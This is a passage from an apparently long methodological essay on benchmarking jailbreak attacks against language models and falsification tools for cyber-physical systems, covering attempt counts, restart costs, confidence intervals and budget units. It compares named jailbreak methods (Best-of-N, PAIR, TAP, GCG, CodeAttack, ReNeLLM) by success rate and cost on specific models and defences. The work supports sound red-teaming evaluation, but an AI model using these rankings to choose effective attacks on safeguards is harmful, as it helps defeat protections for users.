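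Chouldechova and colleagues also propose a baseline that is harder to beat, Best-of-N, which randomly changes the prompt's wording or spelling at each attempt. It requires almost no ingenuity, and unlike plain repetition, it works on a target that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. HarmBench configured its targets to behave this way, so repeating a request would have achieved nothing. How much repetition helps therefore depends on the target's settings, which are part of the estimand.

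### How rates change with the number of attempts

Using the same number of attempts per goal, k, for every tool removes the mismatch, but the choice of k can determine which tool scores higher. Suppose one tool always succeeds on 10% of goals and never on the rest, while another has a 10% chance of success on each attempt at any goal. Both have an expected success rate of 10% with one attempt per goal. With 50 attempts, the first tool's rate is still 10%, while the second's is more than 99%.

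Real tools show milder versions of this. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two methods on HarmBench's goals against GPT-4.1-mini. Random changes to the text did worse than the ADV-LLM method at one attempt but better at 15. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request met 64% of goals on the model Vicuna with up to 25 responses per goal, while a fixed fictional template called DeepInception met 32% with one response. When both could use up to five responses, the rewriting method fell to 16% and the template rose to 66%. Part of that fall may be because the change also cut the rewriting method's starting points from five to one.

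The right k depends on the use. Feng and colleagues argue for large values, because attackers can automate thousands of attempts and a one-shot rate understates the risk they pose. The one-shot rate is more useful to a developer who wants to know how often ordinary users will run into a harmful answer. A benchmark that serves both uses should publish the full curve of success rate against number of attempts.

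The curve costs little extra if the tester keeps every attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives an exact formula. If a tester has stored M attempts at a goal, of which s succeeded, the chance that N of them chosen at random include at least one success is

1 − C(M − s, N) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two successes in 100 stored attempts, the best-of-10 rate for that goal is 1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or about 19%. Averaging over goals gives one point on the curve, and the same stored attempts supply all the others up to M.

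The formula describes an attacker's chances only if the stored attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports a case in which every stored response was genuine, but neither the prompt nor the target varied, so the attempts were all copies of one. The data looked normal on inspection. A tester can guard against this by counting the distinct responses before calculating anything.

Measuring very large k is expensive, so Feng and colleagues extrapolate. They assume that the success chances of the goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, the share of goals still unmet shrinks as a power of the number of attempts:

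unmet after N attempts ≈ unmet after n attempts × (n/N)^α.

The exponent α depends on how many goals have a near-zero chance of being met on any one attempt. If half the goals are unmet after 100 attempts, about 20% will still be unmet after 1,000 if α is 0.4, and about 32% if α is 0.2. In their tests, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

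*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the assumption behind such forecasts. It finds that success does not follow a clean power law, and it attributes the faster rise that others saw at very large N to the limited size of the data sets. Feng and colleagues warn that a fitted α applies to only one combination of goals, tool, target and judge. Their forecasts seem good enough for a rough estimate of risk, but I would not use them to rank two tools whose measured curves are close, because the effect of a small error in α grows with every further attempt.

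### Averages that leave out failed runs

Falsification has a similar flaw in its measure of speed, because Khandait and colleagues average the number of simulations over successful runs only. This measures the effort a tool needs when it succeeds, so a tool that succeeds rarely but after few simulations gets an excellent average.

The 2026 results for SB3, a requirement on one of the synthetic models, contain an extreme case. Four entries found counterexamples with the fixed input format:

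| Entry | Successful runs (of 10) | Mean simulations in successful runs | Expected simulations with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8.0 | 13,508 |
| B | 8 | 203.5 | 579 |
| C | 5 | 502.2 | 2,002 |
| D | 10 | 1,325.0 | 1,325 |

By the published mean, A is 25 times as fast as B. But an engineer who runs A will usually spend 1,500 simulations, find nothing and have to start again. The last column estimates the total cost of restarting until a run succeeds. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, a platform for comparing optimisation algorithms, give the formula. If S is the mean over successful runs, p the success rate and every failed run uses the full 1,500 simulations, the expected cost is

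S + 1500 × (1 − p)/p.

The fraction (1 − p)/p is the average number of failures before the first success. For A it is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which gives 8 + 13,500 = 13,508. For B it is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which gives 203.5 + 375, or about 579. Dividing the total number of simulations a tool used by its number of successes gives the same figures. A drops from first place to last, and D, which looked slowest, moves up to second.

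The competition's tables print the success rate next to the mean, so a careful reader can spot the problem. Peltomäki and Porres (2025) warn in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* that the two must be read together for this reason. The restart cost combines them into a single number with a practical meaning.

That number depends heavily on when a failed run stops. Hansen and colleagues caution that it is likely to be too pessimistic when the organisers impose the cap and fewer than half the runs succeed, as with A. If an engineer stopped each run of A after eight simulations instead of 1,500, and one run in ten still succeeded by then, the expected total would be 8 + 9 × 8 = 80 simulations, well below B's 579. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) applies this idea to a program that solves logic puzzles, and finds that ideal restart times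 would make it about 39% faster on average. The paper also finds that restart times estimated from a fitted model were sometimes far too short, which made the program slower.

A's figure of 80 has the same problem, because it rests on a single success. One success in ten runs is consistent with a true rate from about 0.3% to 45%, so with restarts after eight simulations, A could need an average of anywhere from about 18 to more than 3,000 simulations per success. The reversal in the table holds for tools that run to the 1,500 cap. Measuring how well A does with early restarts would take many more short runs.

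Tools also have their own simulation limits. CRLFal stopped each run after at most 100 simulations. On the car-chasing requirement CC4, it succeeded in eight of ten runs, and the successful runs took a mean of 43.6 simulations. If the tester restarts it after each failure, it needs about 69 simulations on average to succeed, counting each failure as the 100 simulations it used. Wrongly counting each failure as 1,500 simulations raises that average to about 419.

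### How much ten runs can show

A tool that succeeds in all ten runs has an observed rate of 100%, but its true rate may be much lower. If the true rate were 0.69, the chance of ten successes in a row would be 0.69¹⁰, or about 2.5%. This is the conventional cut-off for the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, so the exact interval runs from 0.69 to 1. By the same reasoning, a tool that fails in all ten runs may have a true rate as high as 0.31.

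Some papers report much narrower intervals. Peltomäki and Porres give [1.00, 1.00] for tools that succeeded in all ten runs and [0.00, 0.00] for those that never did. Their method estimates uncertainty from the variation between runs, and ten identical results have none. Taken literally, [1.00, 1.00] would mean that ten runs had proved the tool can never fail. Fifty successes out of fifty would raise the exact lower limit to 0.93, and reaching 0.95 would take 72 out of 72.

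Detecting a difference between tools takes even more data. On AT1, the speed requirement, ForeSee succeeded in eight of ten runs and Ψ-TaLiRo in five. If the two tools were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about a third of the time. With ten runs each, if one tool never succeeds, the other must succeed at least five times for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Hansen and colleagues note that even four successes in 15 are not significantly different from none.

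Language-model benchmarks have more trials, since each goal counts as one, but the intervals are still wide. A rate of 32% on 50 goals is compatible with a true rate between about 20% and 47%. That interval reflects both the choice of goals and random variation in a single run. To separate the two, testers have to repeat the whole experiment. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* did not do this, and it does not claim that its rankings are statistically significant. A narrower interval also does not make two rates comparable if they estimate different quantities. Even with a million goals, comparing 0.89 with 0.31 would still mean comparing 392 attempts with one.

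### Success curves and paired goals

A curve of success against effort makes better use of the same runs than a success rate and a mean. For each number of simulations, it shows the share of runs that have found a counterexample by then. Failed runs stay in the total, so they lower the curve. On SB3, A's curve jumps to 10% at eight simulations and stays there, while B's passes 40% by about 210 simulations and ends at 80%. A is ahead only when very few simulations can be run.

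If some runs stop early, the simple share no longer works, because nobody knows whether a run that stopped at 100 simulations would have succeeded by 150. Peltomäki and Porres use the Kaplan–Meier method, which comes from medicine, where patients leave a trial before it ends. At each simulation count, in order, the method divides the number of runs that succeed by the number still going. It then multiplies the estimated chance of not having succeeded so far by one minus that fraction. A run that stopped at 100 is included up to that point and then left out. This is fair if the reason for stopping is unrelated to the run's chance of success. If a tool stops when its search seems unlikely to succeed, the method will overestimate the tool's success rate.

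The log-rank test checks whether two whole curves differ by more than chance would explain. Peltomäki and Porres used it to compare two versions of their tool OGAN, which start from different kinds of random sample. On the requirement AT1, with 50 runs each and a cap of 300 simulations, the versions succeeded in 82% and 70% of runs, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The log-rank test gave a p-value of 0.014, because the better version also tended to succeed sooner. But AT1 was one of 14 requirements, and even if the versions were identical, a p-value that small would appear for at least one requirement about one time in six. Peltomäki and Porres reasonably conclude that the choice of sample makes no significant difference overall.

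For language models, testers can get more precise comparisons between tools by looking at each goal separately. Most studies give every tool the same goals but publish only the totals. Suppose one tool meets 30 of 50 goals and another meets 20. If the first tool meets all 20 of the second's goals and ten more, equally effective tools would produce a result this one-sided about 0.2% of the time. If instead the first tool alone meets 20 goals and the second alone meets ten, equally effective tools would produce a split at least this uneven about 10% of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, so a reader can tell them apart only if the paper publishes results for each goal.

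### When one failure is enough

Many red teamers want to know whether a system can fail in some way, not how often it does, and a single example is enough to show that it can. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such work from their argument because it produces examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought of, without trying to measure anything.

The exemption applies to finding a counterexample, but not to ranking the tools that might find one. An engineer who needs just one counterexample still wants the tool most likely to find it in the time available, which depends on each tool's success rate and how long each restart takes. The natural quantity to estimate is a best-of-k rate, with k set to the number of attempts the project can make.

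Success rates also matter when a search finds nothing. Suppose an engineer thinks a system is equally likely to have a certain fault or not. If a tool that finds such faults 10% of the time finds nothing, the probability of a fault falls only from 50% to 47%. If the tool finds them 80% of the time, it falls to 17%. To know which applies, the engineer needs a success rate measured on similar systems with the same number of attempts.

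## What counts as an equal budget

A budget is the amount of some resource that a tool may use before it must stop, and the choice of resource can decide which tool ranks higher. Two tools that each make 50 attempts per goal can use very different amounts of compute, because one may send the same prompt 50 times while the other has a large language model write and revise every prompt first.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
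|---|---|---|
| Simulations or target calls | Runs of the system under test | The tool's own computation |
| Tokens | Text that all the models read and write | The size of those models |
| Floating-point operations (FLOPs) | Additions and multiplications inside the models | Prices, hardware and the risk of detection |
| Money | Bills for model access and computers | Anything nobody is billed for |
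| Wall-clock time | Time from start to finish | Differences between machines |

Budgets often leave out preparation and human effort. Preparation is the work done before the first counted attempt, such as training an attack model or collecting prompts that worked elsewhere. Human effort is the time people spend writing templates, adapting a tool to a new target or choosing its settings.

### Why ARCH-COMP counts simulations

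In 2021, Ernst and colleagues gave two reasons for counting simulations instead of time. Participants had run their tools on different machines and in different years, so their times were not comparable. The simulator also typically takes far longer than the tool's own calculations, so the number of simulations is a reasonable stand-in for time.

The second reason holds for some simulators but not others. Suppose one tool needs 500 simulations and spends no time choosing them, while another needs only 50 but computes for ten seconds before each. If a simulation takes an hour, the first tool finishes in 500 hours and the second in about 50. If a simulation takes half a second, the first tool needs about four minutes and the second almost nine. They take equal time when a simulation lasts about 1.1 seconds. ARIsTEO was built for models that take hours per simulation, and the competition's unit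 works well for those.

Corso and colleagues suggested in their 2020 survey that the competition add a measure of running time. *ARCH-COMP 2022 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2022) describes the organisers' attempt to do so. They asked each team for its tool's simulation time and total running time, since the ratio of the two should depend less on the machine than the times themselves. The data were too inconsistent for a comparison, but the report's tables still include the ratios for Ψ-TaLiRo. When the input format was unrestricted, simulation made up 94% of Ψ-TaLiRo's running time on one car-chasing requirement, CC4, and only 21% on another, CCx. Most of the time on CCx therefore went into calculations that the competition does not count.

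Two years later the organisers removed the ratio from the main tables because teams were using different formulas for it, according to Khandait, Formica and colleagues (2024) in *ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report*. Khandait and colleagues plan to bring it back once they have defined it. Even the figures for a single algorithm are ambiguous. For Part-X on the speed requirement AT1, the 2022 report gives 70.7% as the share of time spent outside the simulator, but the 2026 report reprints the same number as the share spent simulating, so the simulator took either 29% or 71% of the time.

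### Different allowances under one cap

The 2026 rules allow each tool 1,500 simulations per run on each requirement, but several entries worked with something else.

Ψ-TaLiRo's main algorithm spread 1,500 simulations over all the requirements of a model. The automatic transmission has ten requirements, so a tool that attacks them separately may use up to 15,000. On AT6b with the fixed input format, Ψ-TaLiRo succeeded in six of ten runs and uniform random sampling in all ten. Their budgets were unequal, because random sampling could use 1,500 simulations on AT6b alone, while Ψ-TaLiRo was also searching for violations of the nine other requirements. Sharing simulations also has an advantage, since a tool can check each one against all ten requirements.

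CRLFal was limited to 100 simulations per run, which can only have lowered its success rate, so its good results can safely be compared with those of tools that were allowed more. It succeeded in every run on the ten transmission requirements, and its mean simulation counts for them add up to about 306. That total would have fitted easily within Ψ-TaLiRo's shared budget, so the sharing does not explain why CRLFal did better.

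GLLMPro asks GPT-5 for new inputs in batches of up to eight. It discards any that are malformed, repeated or out of range, and only the rest count towards its limit. This is consistent with counting simulations, because the simulator never runs the discarded inputs. But generating them with GPT-5 still costs money. On AT6b, GLLMPro's successful runs took a mean of 316.7 simulations, which implies an average of at least 40 requests to GPT-5, and more if the tool discarded many proposals. The competition's tables don't give the number of requests or tokens, so readers can't work out the tool's cost from them.

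Part-X had a configured maximum of 2,000 simulations. Khandait and colleagues report all of these settings, so a careful reader can allow for them, but someone who looks only at the results tables would assume that every entry had the same budget.

### How the cap rose from 300 to 1,500

The 2019 limits, 50 runs of 300 simulations for each requirement, still applied in 2021. In 2022 the organisers dropped the simulation cap to better gauge how difficult the requirements were, and cut the number of runs to ten to keep the total time manageable. Some tools kept their own limits, with ARIsTEO still stopping at 300 simulations and Ψ-TaLiRo at 2,000. By 2024 ARIsTEO and ATheNA were using 1,500, which is the general limit in 2026.

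The maximum total is still 15,000 simulations, but the organisers now divide it into ten runs of 1,500 instead of 50 runs of 300. This allows longer searches but makes the success rates less precise. The new arrangement is better for requirements that take hundreds of simulations to violate, but worse for telling apart two tools that both succeed quickly.

ARIsTEO's results on AT54, the fourth-gear counterpart of AT51, show how much a cap on simulations can understate what a tool can do. With a free choice of input format and a limit of 300 simulations, ARIsTEO succeeded in three of 50 runs in 2021, after an average of 295 simulations. In 2022, under the same limit, it failed in all ten runs. In 2026 it succeeded in all ten, with a mean of about 740 simulations and a median of 830. Its team may have made other changes in the meantime, but at least half of the 2026 successes took far more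 than 300 simulations.

### Work done before the count starts

In 2019 a tool called falsify seemed far ahead of the others. It trains a reinforcement-learning agent to build an input step by step. On many requirements, it found a counterexample with its first simulation in all 50 runs. Corso and colleagues later described this as a single simulation "after training", and Peltomäki and Porres write that falsify trains its agent in advance. If its developers ran the 2019 entry this way, the published count left out the training, which was most of the work.

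The organisers, Ernst and colleagues, however, mention no earlier training in their 2019 report and call the result remarkable because falsify does all its sampling and tuning "on the fly". *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Akazaki, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the method, supports this account. Its agent learned during the search, and every simulation counted, up to 200 per run. On a requirement about gear changes, when every method could move the pedals every second, the agent needed a median of one simulation, as did two standard optimisation methods that learn nothing in advance. A quick success on such a requirement therefore needs no hidden training.

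Results with the fixed input format are harder to explain this way, because the pedals can move only every five seconds. On AT52, a similar requirement for second gear, random sampling needed 74 simulations on average in 2026, whereas falsify needed exactly one in each of its 50 runs in 2019. An untrained agent makes only six or seven choices in a 30-second run, so it has little to learn from before the run ends. It could still have succeeded if its starting behaviour happened to suit the requirement. The tool Breach, which tries extreme pedal positions first, found a counterexample on its third simulation every time. On AT1, falsify took about 126 simulations on average in the runs that succeeded, which suggests that it was learning during the counted simulations. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the 2019 entry was trained beforehand.

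FalCAuN first runs simulations to learn a simplified model of the system, then runs more to test that model. In 2021, Ernst and colleagues published its results both with and without the learning simulations counted towards the limit of 300, so the effect of that choice is clear. On AT1 with a free input format, FalCAuN succeeded in none of 50 runs when the learning simulations counted and in 48 when they did not. In 2022, with no limit, it succeeded in all ten runs and needed 3,178 simulations on average.

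Neither count is wrong in every situation. FalCAuN can reuse what it has learned to test other requirements on the same system, so an engineer with 20 requirements pays for the learning once. If preparation costs P, the tool uses it for n goals and each goal then costs c, the average cost per goal is

P/n + c.

Suppose a tool takes 3,000 simulations to prepare (P) and then 50 for each requirement (c). Testing one requirement takes 3,050 simulations, but testing 20 takes an average of 200 each. A tool that needs no preparation and 400 simulations per requirement uses far fewer for one requirement but twice as many for 20. The first tool uses fewer in total from nine requirements onward. A benchmark that reports only c favours tools with a lot of preparation, and one that adds all of P to every requirement favours tools with none. Publishing P and c separately lets readers calculate the total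 for their own number of requirements (n).

Human effort works the same way but is harder to measure. In 2021 the tool zlscheck violated AT1 in every run with the free format, after an average of 3.4 simulations. Its developers had first rewritten all the competition's models by hand in another programming language, which lets the tool calculate how a small change in the input would affect the robustness value. Khandait and colleagues mention that tuning some tools for each experiment can take a lot of time. Nobody reports these hours, though they may matter more to an engineer with one model to test than the difference between three simulations and 300.

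### Giving every attack the same number of target calls

Three studies from 2026 try to give attacks on language models equal budgets, each measured in a different unit. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts calls to the target model. It tested 11 attack methods that need only the target's answers, and allowed each up to 100 calls per goal. Every response counts as one call, even if the provider returns several together, and the search stops at the first success. Some of the attacks use a second language model, called an attacker model, to write prompts. The study used the same small attacker model for all of them and recorded the calls to it separately.

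They chose target calls because every such attack must make them and anyone can count them. Providers also limit the rate of requests and may suspend accounts that keep sending suspicious ones, so an attack that needs 100 calls is easier to stop than one that needs five, even if both cost almost nothing to run.

The ranking changed with the number of calls. The target was Llama 3.1 8B, and the goals were HarmBench's 200 standard text behaviours. Within five calls, TAP, an attack that uses an attacker model, met 60.5% of the goals and Best-of-N met 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead by 96.0% to 91.5%. TAP's early lead is much too large to be chance. The evidence that Best-of-N overtakes it on this target is weaker, because the later lead is only nine goals. If the two results were independent samples, equally good attacks would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time.

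The target mattered at least as much. On GPT-4o, with 100 calls allowed, TAP reached 85.0% and Best-of-N 54.5%. These are some of the averages over all five targets:

| Attack | Uses an attacker model | Average success rate | Average target calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Yes | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack | No | 90.7% | At most 8 |
| Best-of-N | No | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| TAP | Yes | 70.3% | 40.3 |
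| PAIR | Yes | 60.8% | 47.8 |

He and colleagues compared attacks that use an attacker model, counting calls to both the target and the attacker model. ReNeLLM generally needed the fewest target calls but more attacker calls, because it may have the attacker model rewrite a prompt many times before it sends anything to the target. PAIR needed more target calls and far fewer attacker calls. None of these attacks was best on both counts at every level of success.

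CodeAttack has the opposite problem, since it used only eight of its 100 calls. He and colleagues tried each of its eight fixed templates once, with the target set to give the same answer to a repeated prompt. If the target's answers could vary, an attacker might use the remaining calls to retry the templates, so 90.7% is not necessarily the most that CodeAttack can achieve with 100 calls. An equal limit caps the calls each tool can make, but it does not ensure that every tool has a sensible way to use them all.

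### Counting computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count FLOPs instead, and compare this with the way cryptographers rate a cipher by the work needed to break it. The usual estimate for a language model is

FLOPs ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens.

The parameters are the numbers the model learned in training. Each one takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token the model processes, which gives the factor of two. The formula covers the forward pass, the calculation that produces an answer. Methods that use gradients also need a backward pass, which takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those parameters count in the formula.

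The choice of budget unit can reverse a ranking, as an invented example shows. Tool A makes random changes to a prompt and needs 30 target calls. Tool B needs only ten, but it runs an attacker model before each one. The target has 8 billion parameters and processes 500 tokens per call, while the attacker has 70 billion and processes 1,500. At 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, a target call uses 8 trillion FLOPs (TFLOPs) and an attacker call uses 210 TFLOPs. Suppose the target's provider charges 1 cent per call and the attacker costs 0.2 cents per call to run. Tool A then uses less compute in total (240 TFLOPs against 2,180), but Tool B costs less (12 cents against 30).

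| Unit | Tool A | Tool B | Cheaper tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target calls | 30 | 10 | B |
| Tokens | 15,000 | 20,000 | A |
| TFLOPs | 240 | 2,180 | A |
| Money | 30 cents | 12 cents | B |

The tools are the same in every row. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that FLOPs can be multiplied by a factor that depends on the hardware or contract to give money, energy or time, so the ranking is the same in any of these units. This is true if the same factor applies to all the computation. Here it does not, because the tester pays the provider far more per FLOP for the target than they pay for the attacker model.

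In their own experiments, Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three attacks. JailBroken picks one of eight fixed templates at random at each step. PAIR has an attacker model revise the prompt. GCG uses the target's gradients to adjust its added string. Each had up to ten steps per goal, and the team repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. On three of the models, PAIR met more goals in ten steps but JailBroken needed less computation to reach a success rate of 50%:

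| Target | Success in 10 steps: PAIR | Success in 10 steps: JailBroken | TFLOPs to reach 50%: PAIR | TFLOPs to reach 50%: JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (DPO version) | 75% | 67% | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97% | 94% | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98% | 86% | 31.3 | 21.2 |

This reversal may have another cause besides the change of unit. The first pair of columns compares the attacks after ten steps, and the second compares them when they reach 50% success, which may happen much earlier. JailBroken could be ahead at that point in steps as well as in FLOPs. To isolate the effect of the unit, a tester would have to compare the two attacks at the same success rate, once in steps and once in FLOPs.

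How a benchmark counts the judge's compute also matters. Ehghaghi and colleagues include it in each attack's total. Their judge is an 8-billion-parameter model that checks every answer, with an average input of 1,800 to 2,200 tokens, so by their formula one verdict takes about 32 TFLOPs. A target of the same size needs only 4 TFLOPs to produce an answer of 250 tokens, so judging would account for most of the compute attributed to the attack. However, the published totals do not fit these lengths. Against the smallest Qwen model, JailBroken reaches 50% after 8.2 TFLOPs, which is less than a single verdict should take. The absolute numbers therefore need care. The ratios between attacks need some care too, because a higher figure for the judge would add the same amount to every step of PAIR and JailBroken and so make the attacker model's share less important.

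The study is more convincing about GCG. One GCG step evaluates 128 candidate strings and calculates a gradient, which together take as much computation as 131 forward passes over a short text. Counting steps treats this as equal to filling in a template. With one model, one seed and 200 goals, GCG took three to ten hours on a GPU, while the other two attacks took half an hour to an hour.

### Ready-made attacks

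A stored list of prompts needs no attacker model or gradients, so it takes almost no compute or money to run and looks excellent when the budget is set in FLOPs or money. It also does well when the budget is set in target calls, if the list is short and well chosen. A single CodeAttack template met 62% of goals on Llama 3.1 8B with one call per goal, and PAIR and Best-of-N were still below that after ten calls per goal.

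None of these units includes the earlier work of finding those templates. Whether it should count depends on the question. An attacker can download a published list for free, so a developer who wants to know how exposed a model is today should leave that work out. A researcher who wants to know which tool is better at discovering attacks has to include it. A fixed list also can't adapt when it stops working. DeepInception's eight templates met 56.5% of goals on Llama 3.1 8B and none on the larger of two downloadable gpt-oss models from OpenAI.

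*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies which attacks from such a stock to try first. It uses 30 attacks already reproduced by Jailbreak Foundry, a framework that turns published attack papers into working code. For each of 100 goals, a scheduler ranks the 30 attacks and may try five. The simplest scheduler ranks them by how often they succeeded on 50 earlier requests. Another has a language model adjust that order to suit the goal and the target, and two more learn from results as they go.

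On GPT-5.2 without extra defences, the simple sorting met 77% of the goals within five attempts, and the version with a language model met 79%. This two-point difference is too small to rank the schedulers. With the Backtranslation defence, the language model's order raised the success rate of the first attempt by 19 percentage points. The old success rates had become poor predictors because the defence blocked some attacks more than others.

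This study reports the tokens that the attacks use separately from those that the language model uses to choose the order. However, its limit of five attempts per goal excludes the earlier testing of 30 attacks on 50 requests, which takes 1,500 attack runs per target. Spread over the benchmark's 100 goals, this testing adds 15 runs per goal, three times the stated limit, so the five-attempt budget understates the effort in a small testing programme. Over 10,000 goals, it would add only 0.15 runs per goal, and the budget would be nearly accurate.

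### Closed models and defences that raise the cost

A tester cannot calculate FLOPs for a closed model unless its developer reveals how many parameters it uses. In the example above, tool B saves 20 target calls and spends 2,100 TFLOPs on its attacker model. It therefore uses less computation overall if the target has over 105 billion parameters. An outsider may not know whether a closed target is that large, and so cannot say which tool uses less computation. A tester can still publish the break-even size. If it is very large or very small, such as one trillion or one billion parameters, a rough guess at the target's size may be enough to tell which tool uses less.

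Tokens and money are easier to record for closed models, because providers bill for them. But providers can change their prices for business reasons. If the target model's price is halved, every tool becomes cheaper to run even though the tools haven't changed, and those that use the target model most gain the most. A table of dollar costs should therefore give the date and the number of tokens for each model, so that others can recalculate the costs with new prices.

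A defence that forces attackers to use more calls or computation is useful even if determined attackers still succeed. Ehghaghi and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models, one that complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and one that complies on the tenth. Both have a success rate of 100% after ten attempts, but counting calls or computation shows the difference between them.

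The same defence can also raise the compute one attack needs and lower the compute another needs. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3 4B with a version that had extra safety training. PAIR needed 31.3 TFLOPs to reach 50% on the original and 44.8 on the version with extra training. GCG did not reach 50% on the original within ten steps, but it did so on the other version after 189 TFLOPs. A developer would conclude that the training had worked if they tested only with PAIR, but that it had backfired if they tested only with GCG.

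Some defences add computation without making the attacker do more. SmoothLLM, for example, sends several altered copies of each prompt to the model and combines the answers. With ten copies, the attacker still makes one request, but the model does about ten times the work. If a tester counts all of that work as the attacker's effort, the defence seems to make the model ten times harder to break, even if the attack succeeds as often as before. The right measure of the attacker's effort here is the number of requests, or the price if the provider passes on the extra cost. The defence's computation belongs in a separate column for the defender.

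### Fixed budgets and the settings a tool was designed for

One argument against using equal budgets at all is that a tool's developers choose its settings for a certain amount of searching, so a different limit may test something they never intended. Jailbreak Foundry applies this argument when checking its reproductions, running each attack under the original paper's settings. That is the right choice for this purpose, because if a reproduced attack has a much lower success rate than the paper reported, a difference in budget can't be the explanation.

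Original settings are a poor basis for a ranking because they favor the tool whose developers allowed it the largest budget. But a common limit can also be unfair. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG for ten steps, while Huang and colleagues ran it for 500 in the comparison described earlier. GCG's 52% success rate on the DPO version of Tulu 3 after ten steps may be a poor guide to what it can do with a full search. Allowing 500 steps would remove this objection but give GCG far more computation than the other attacks had.

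A search cut off at a limit can also do worse than one planned for that limit. Ψ-TaLiRo begins with 100 sampled inputs, before its optimiser has learned anything. On the fuel-control requirement AFC27, it succeeded in all ten runs after a median of 101 simulations. A cap of 100 would have turned at least half of those successes into failures, but its developers could have chosen a smaller initial sample if they had known about the cap. A fair comparison therefore requires announcing the limit in advance and letting each team adjust its tool to it, using problems that are not part of the test.

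A tester can combine the two approaches by running each tool once with its original settings, to show that it works as its developers intended, and again under common limits. If a tool does well in the first test and badly in the second, readers learn that it needs a large budget, which is more useful than either result alone.

### Which unit suits which claim

No unit is the fairest for every purpose, so the choice has to follow from what the tester wants to conclude.

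| Claim | Suitable unit |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can break a public service | Target calls, plus the money they would spend |
| A search algorithm makes good use of feedback | Simulations or target calls, including those used for training |
| An attacker who has the model's weights needs a certain effort | FLOPs, with the judge listed separately |
| A tool suits a particular testing project | Money, elapsed time and staff hours, with preparation divided by the number of goals |

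Each of these claims can be true of a different tool. In the example, tool B is the greater threat to a public service, while tool A uses less computation. A paper that calls either tool "more efficient" needs to say in which sense.

Sometimes the choice of budget unit doesn't affect which tool ranks higher. If one tool reaches the same success rate as another with fewer target calls, fewer attacker calls and less preparation, and its calls are no larger, it is better however anyone weighs these resources. Testers can look for such cases first. If a tool uses less of one resource but more of another, they have to say which resource matters or leave the two tools unranked.

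A single success rate is enough when outside circumstances fix the budget, for instance if a service blocks every account after 20 suspicious requests. It is also enough to show which tool is better if one leads at every budget readers might plausibly have, although the size of the lead may vary. In other cases, the tester should publish the whole curve of success against budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, a reader who can make five calls should choose TAP over Best-of-N, but one who can make 100 can choose Best-of-N and has little reason to use an attacker model. If the tester also logs the model and token count of every call, others can redraw the curve in the unit they need.

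## How to measure whether a tool finds different failures

Suppose two tools search the same chatbot with the same budget. The first finds a thousand slightly reworded prompts that all draw out one forbidden answer. The second finds ten prompts that each expose a separate weakness. A developer who wants to repair the chatbot learns of ten weaknesses from the second tool and only one from the first, even though the first scores a hundred times higher by raw count.

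Attack success rate only partly measures whether a tool finds different failures. It counts each goal once, however many prompts achieve it, so rewording a successful prompt for the same goal doesn't raise the score. But a tool with a single trick that works on every goal scores 100%, and its score may fall to zero once the developer blocks that trick.

### Inputs, behaviours and causes

Failures can differ in their input, the resulting behaviour, or the underlying cause. In the automatic transmission model, slightly different pedal movements can all make the car pass 120 too early, which breaks the speed requirement AT1. AT2 forbids a different behaviour, an engine speed of 4,750 revolutions per minute or more in the first ten seconds, but the same heavy throttle may well cause both failures. For a language model, two prompts on unrelated subjects may both succeed because safety training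 never covered requests in a certain format.

The causes of failures matter most for repairs and are the hardest to count. Software engineers have the same problem with fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and records the ones that crash it. Fuzzing tools often sort crashes by the path the program took, or by the functions that were running when it stopped. Sorting by path counts one bug many times if the program can reach it by many paths, and sorting by function may count two bugs as one if they crash the same function. Fixing the bugs gives a more reliable count. A developer fixes one bug and reruns all the crashing inputs, and those that no longer crash probably shared that bug.

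Other testers compare the circumstances of each failure. SBFT, a workshop on search-based and fuzz testing, hosts a competition in which tools design roads that make a simulated self-driving car leave its lane. The organisers have measured variety by comparing the stretches of road where the failures happened, so a second failure on a nearly identical bend adds little to the score. This gives more detail than a count of failures, but it still compares inputs rather than causes.

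### What ARCH-COMP's tables leave out

A falsification run stops at its first counterexample, so it cannot show whether a tool would have found a second, different one. FlexiFal lets users choose how many counterexamples to find, and its team chose one. Ten runs can produce ten counterexamples, but the competition's tables don't compare them. GLLMPro falsified AT1 on its first simulation in all ten runs, quite possibly with much the same full-throttle input each time.

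The requirement AT6abc combines three requirements, and breaking any one of them breaks it. They limit a low-revving car to a speed of 35 for 4 seconds (AT6a), 50 for 8 seconds (AT6b) and 65 for 20 seconds (AT6c). With free inputs, random sampling needed an average of about 74 simulations to break AT6a, 251 to break AT6b and 185 to break AT6c, so most random counterexamples to AT6abc are probably violations of AT6a. A tool that always broke AT6a and never the other two would still get a perfect score on AT6abc.

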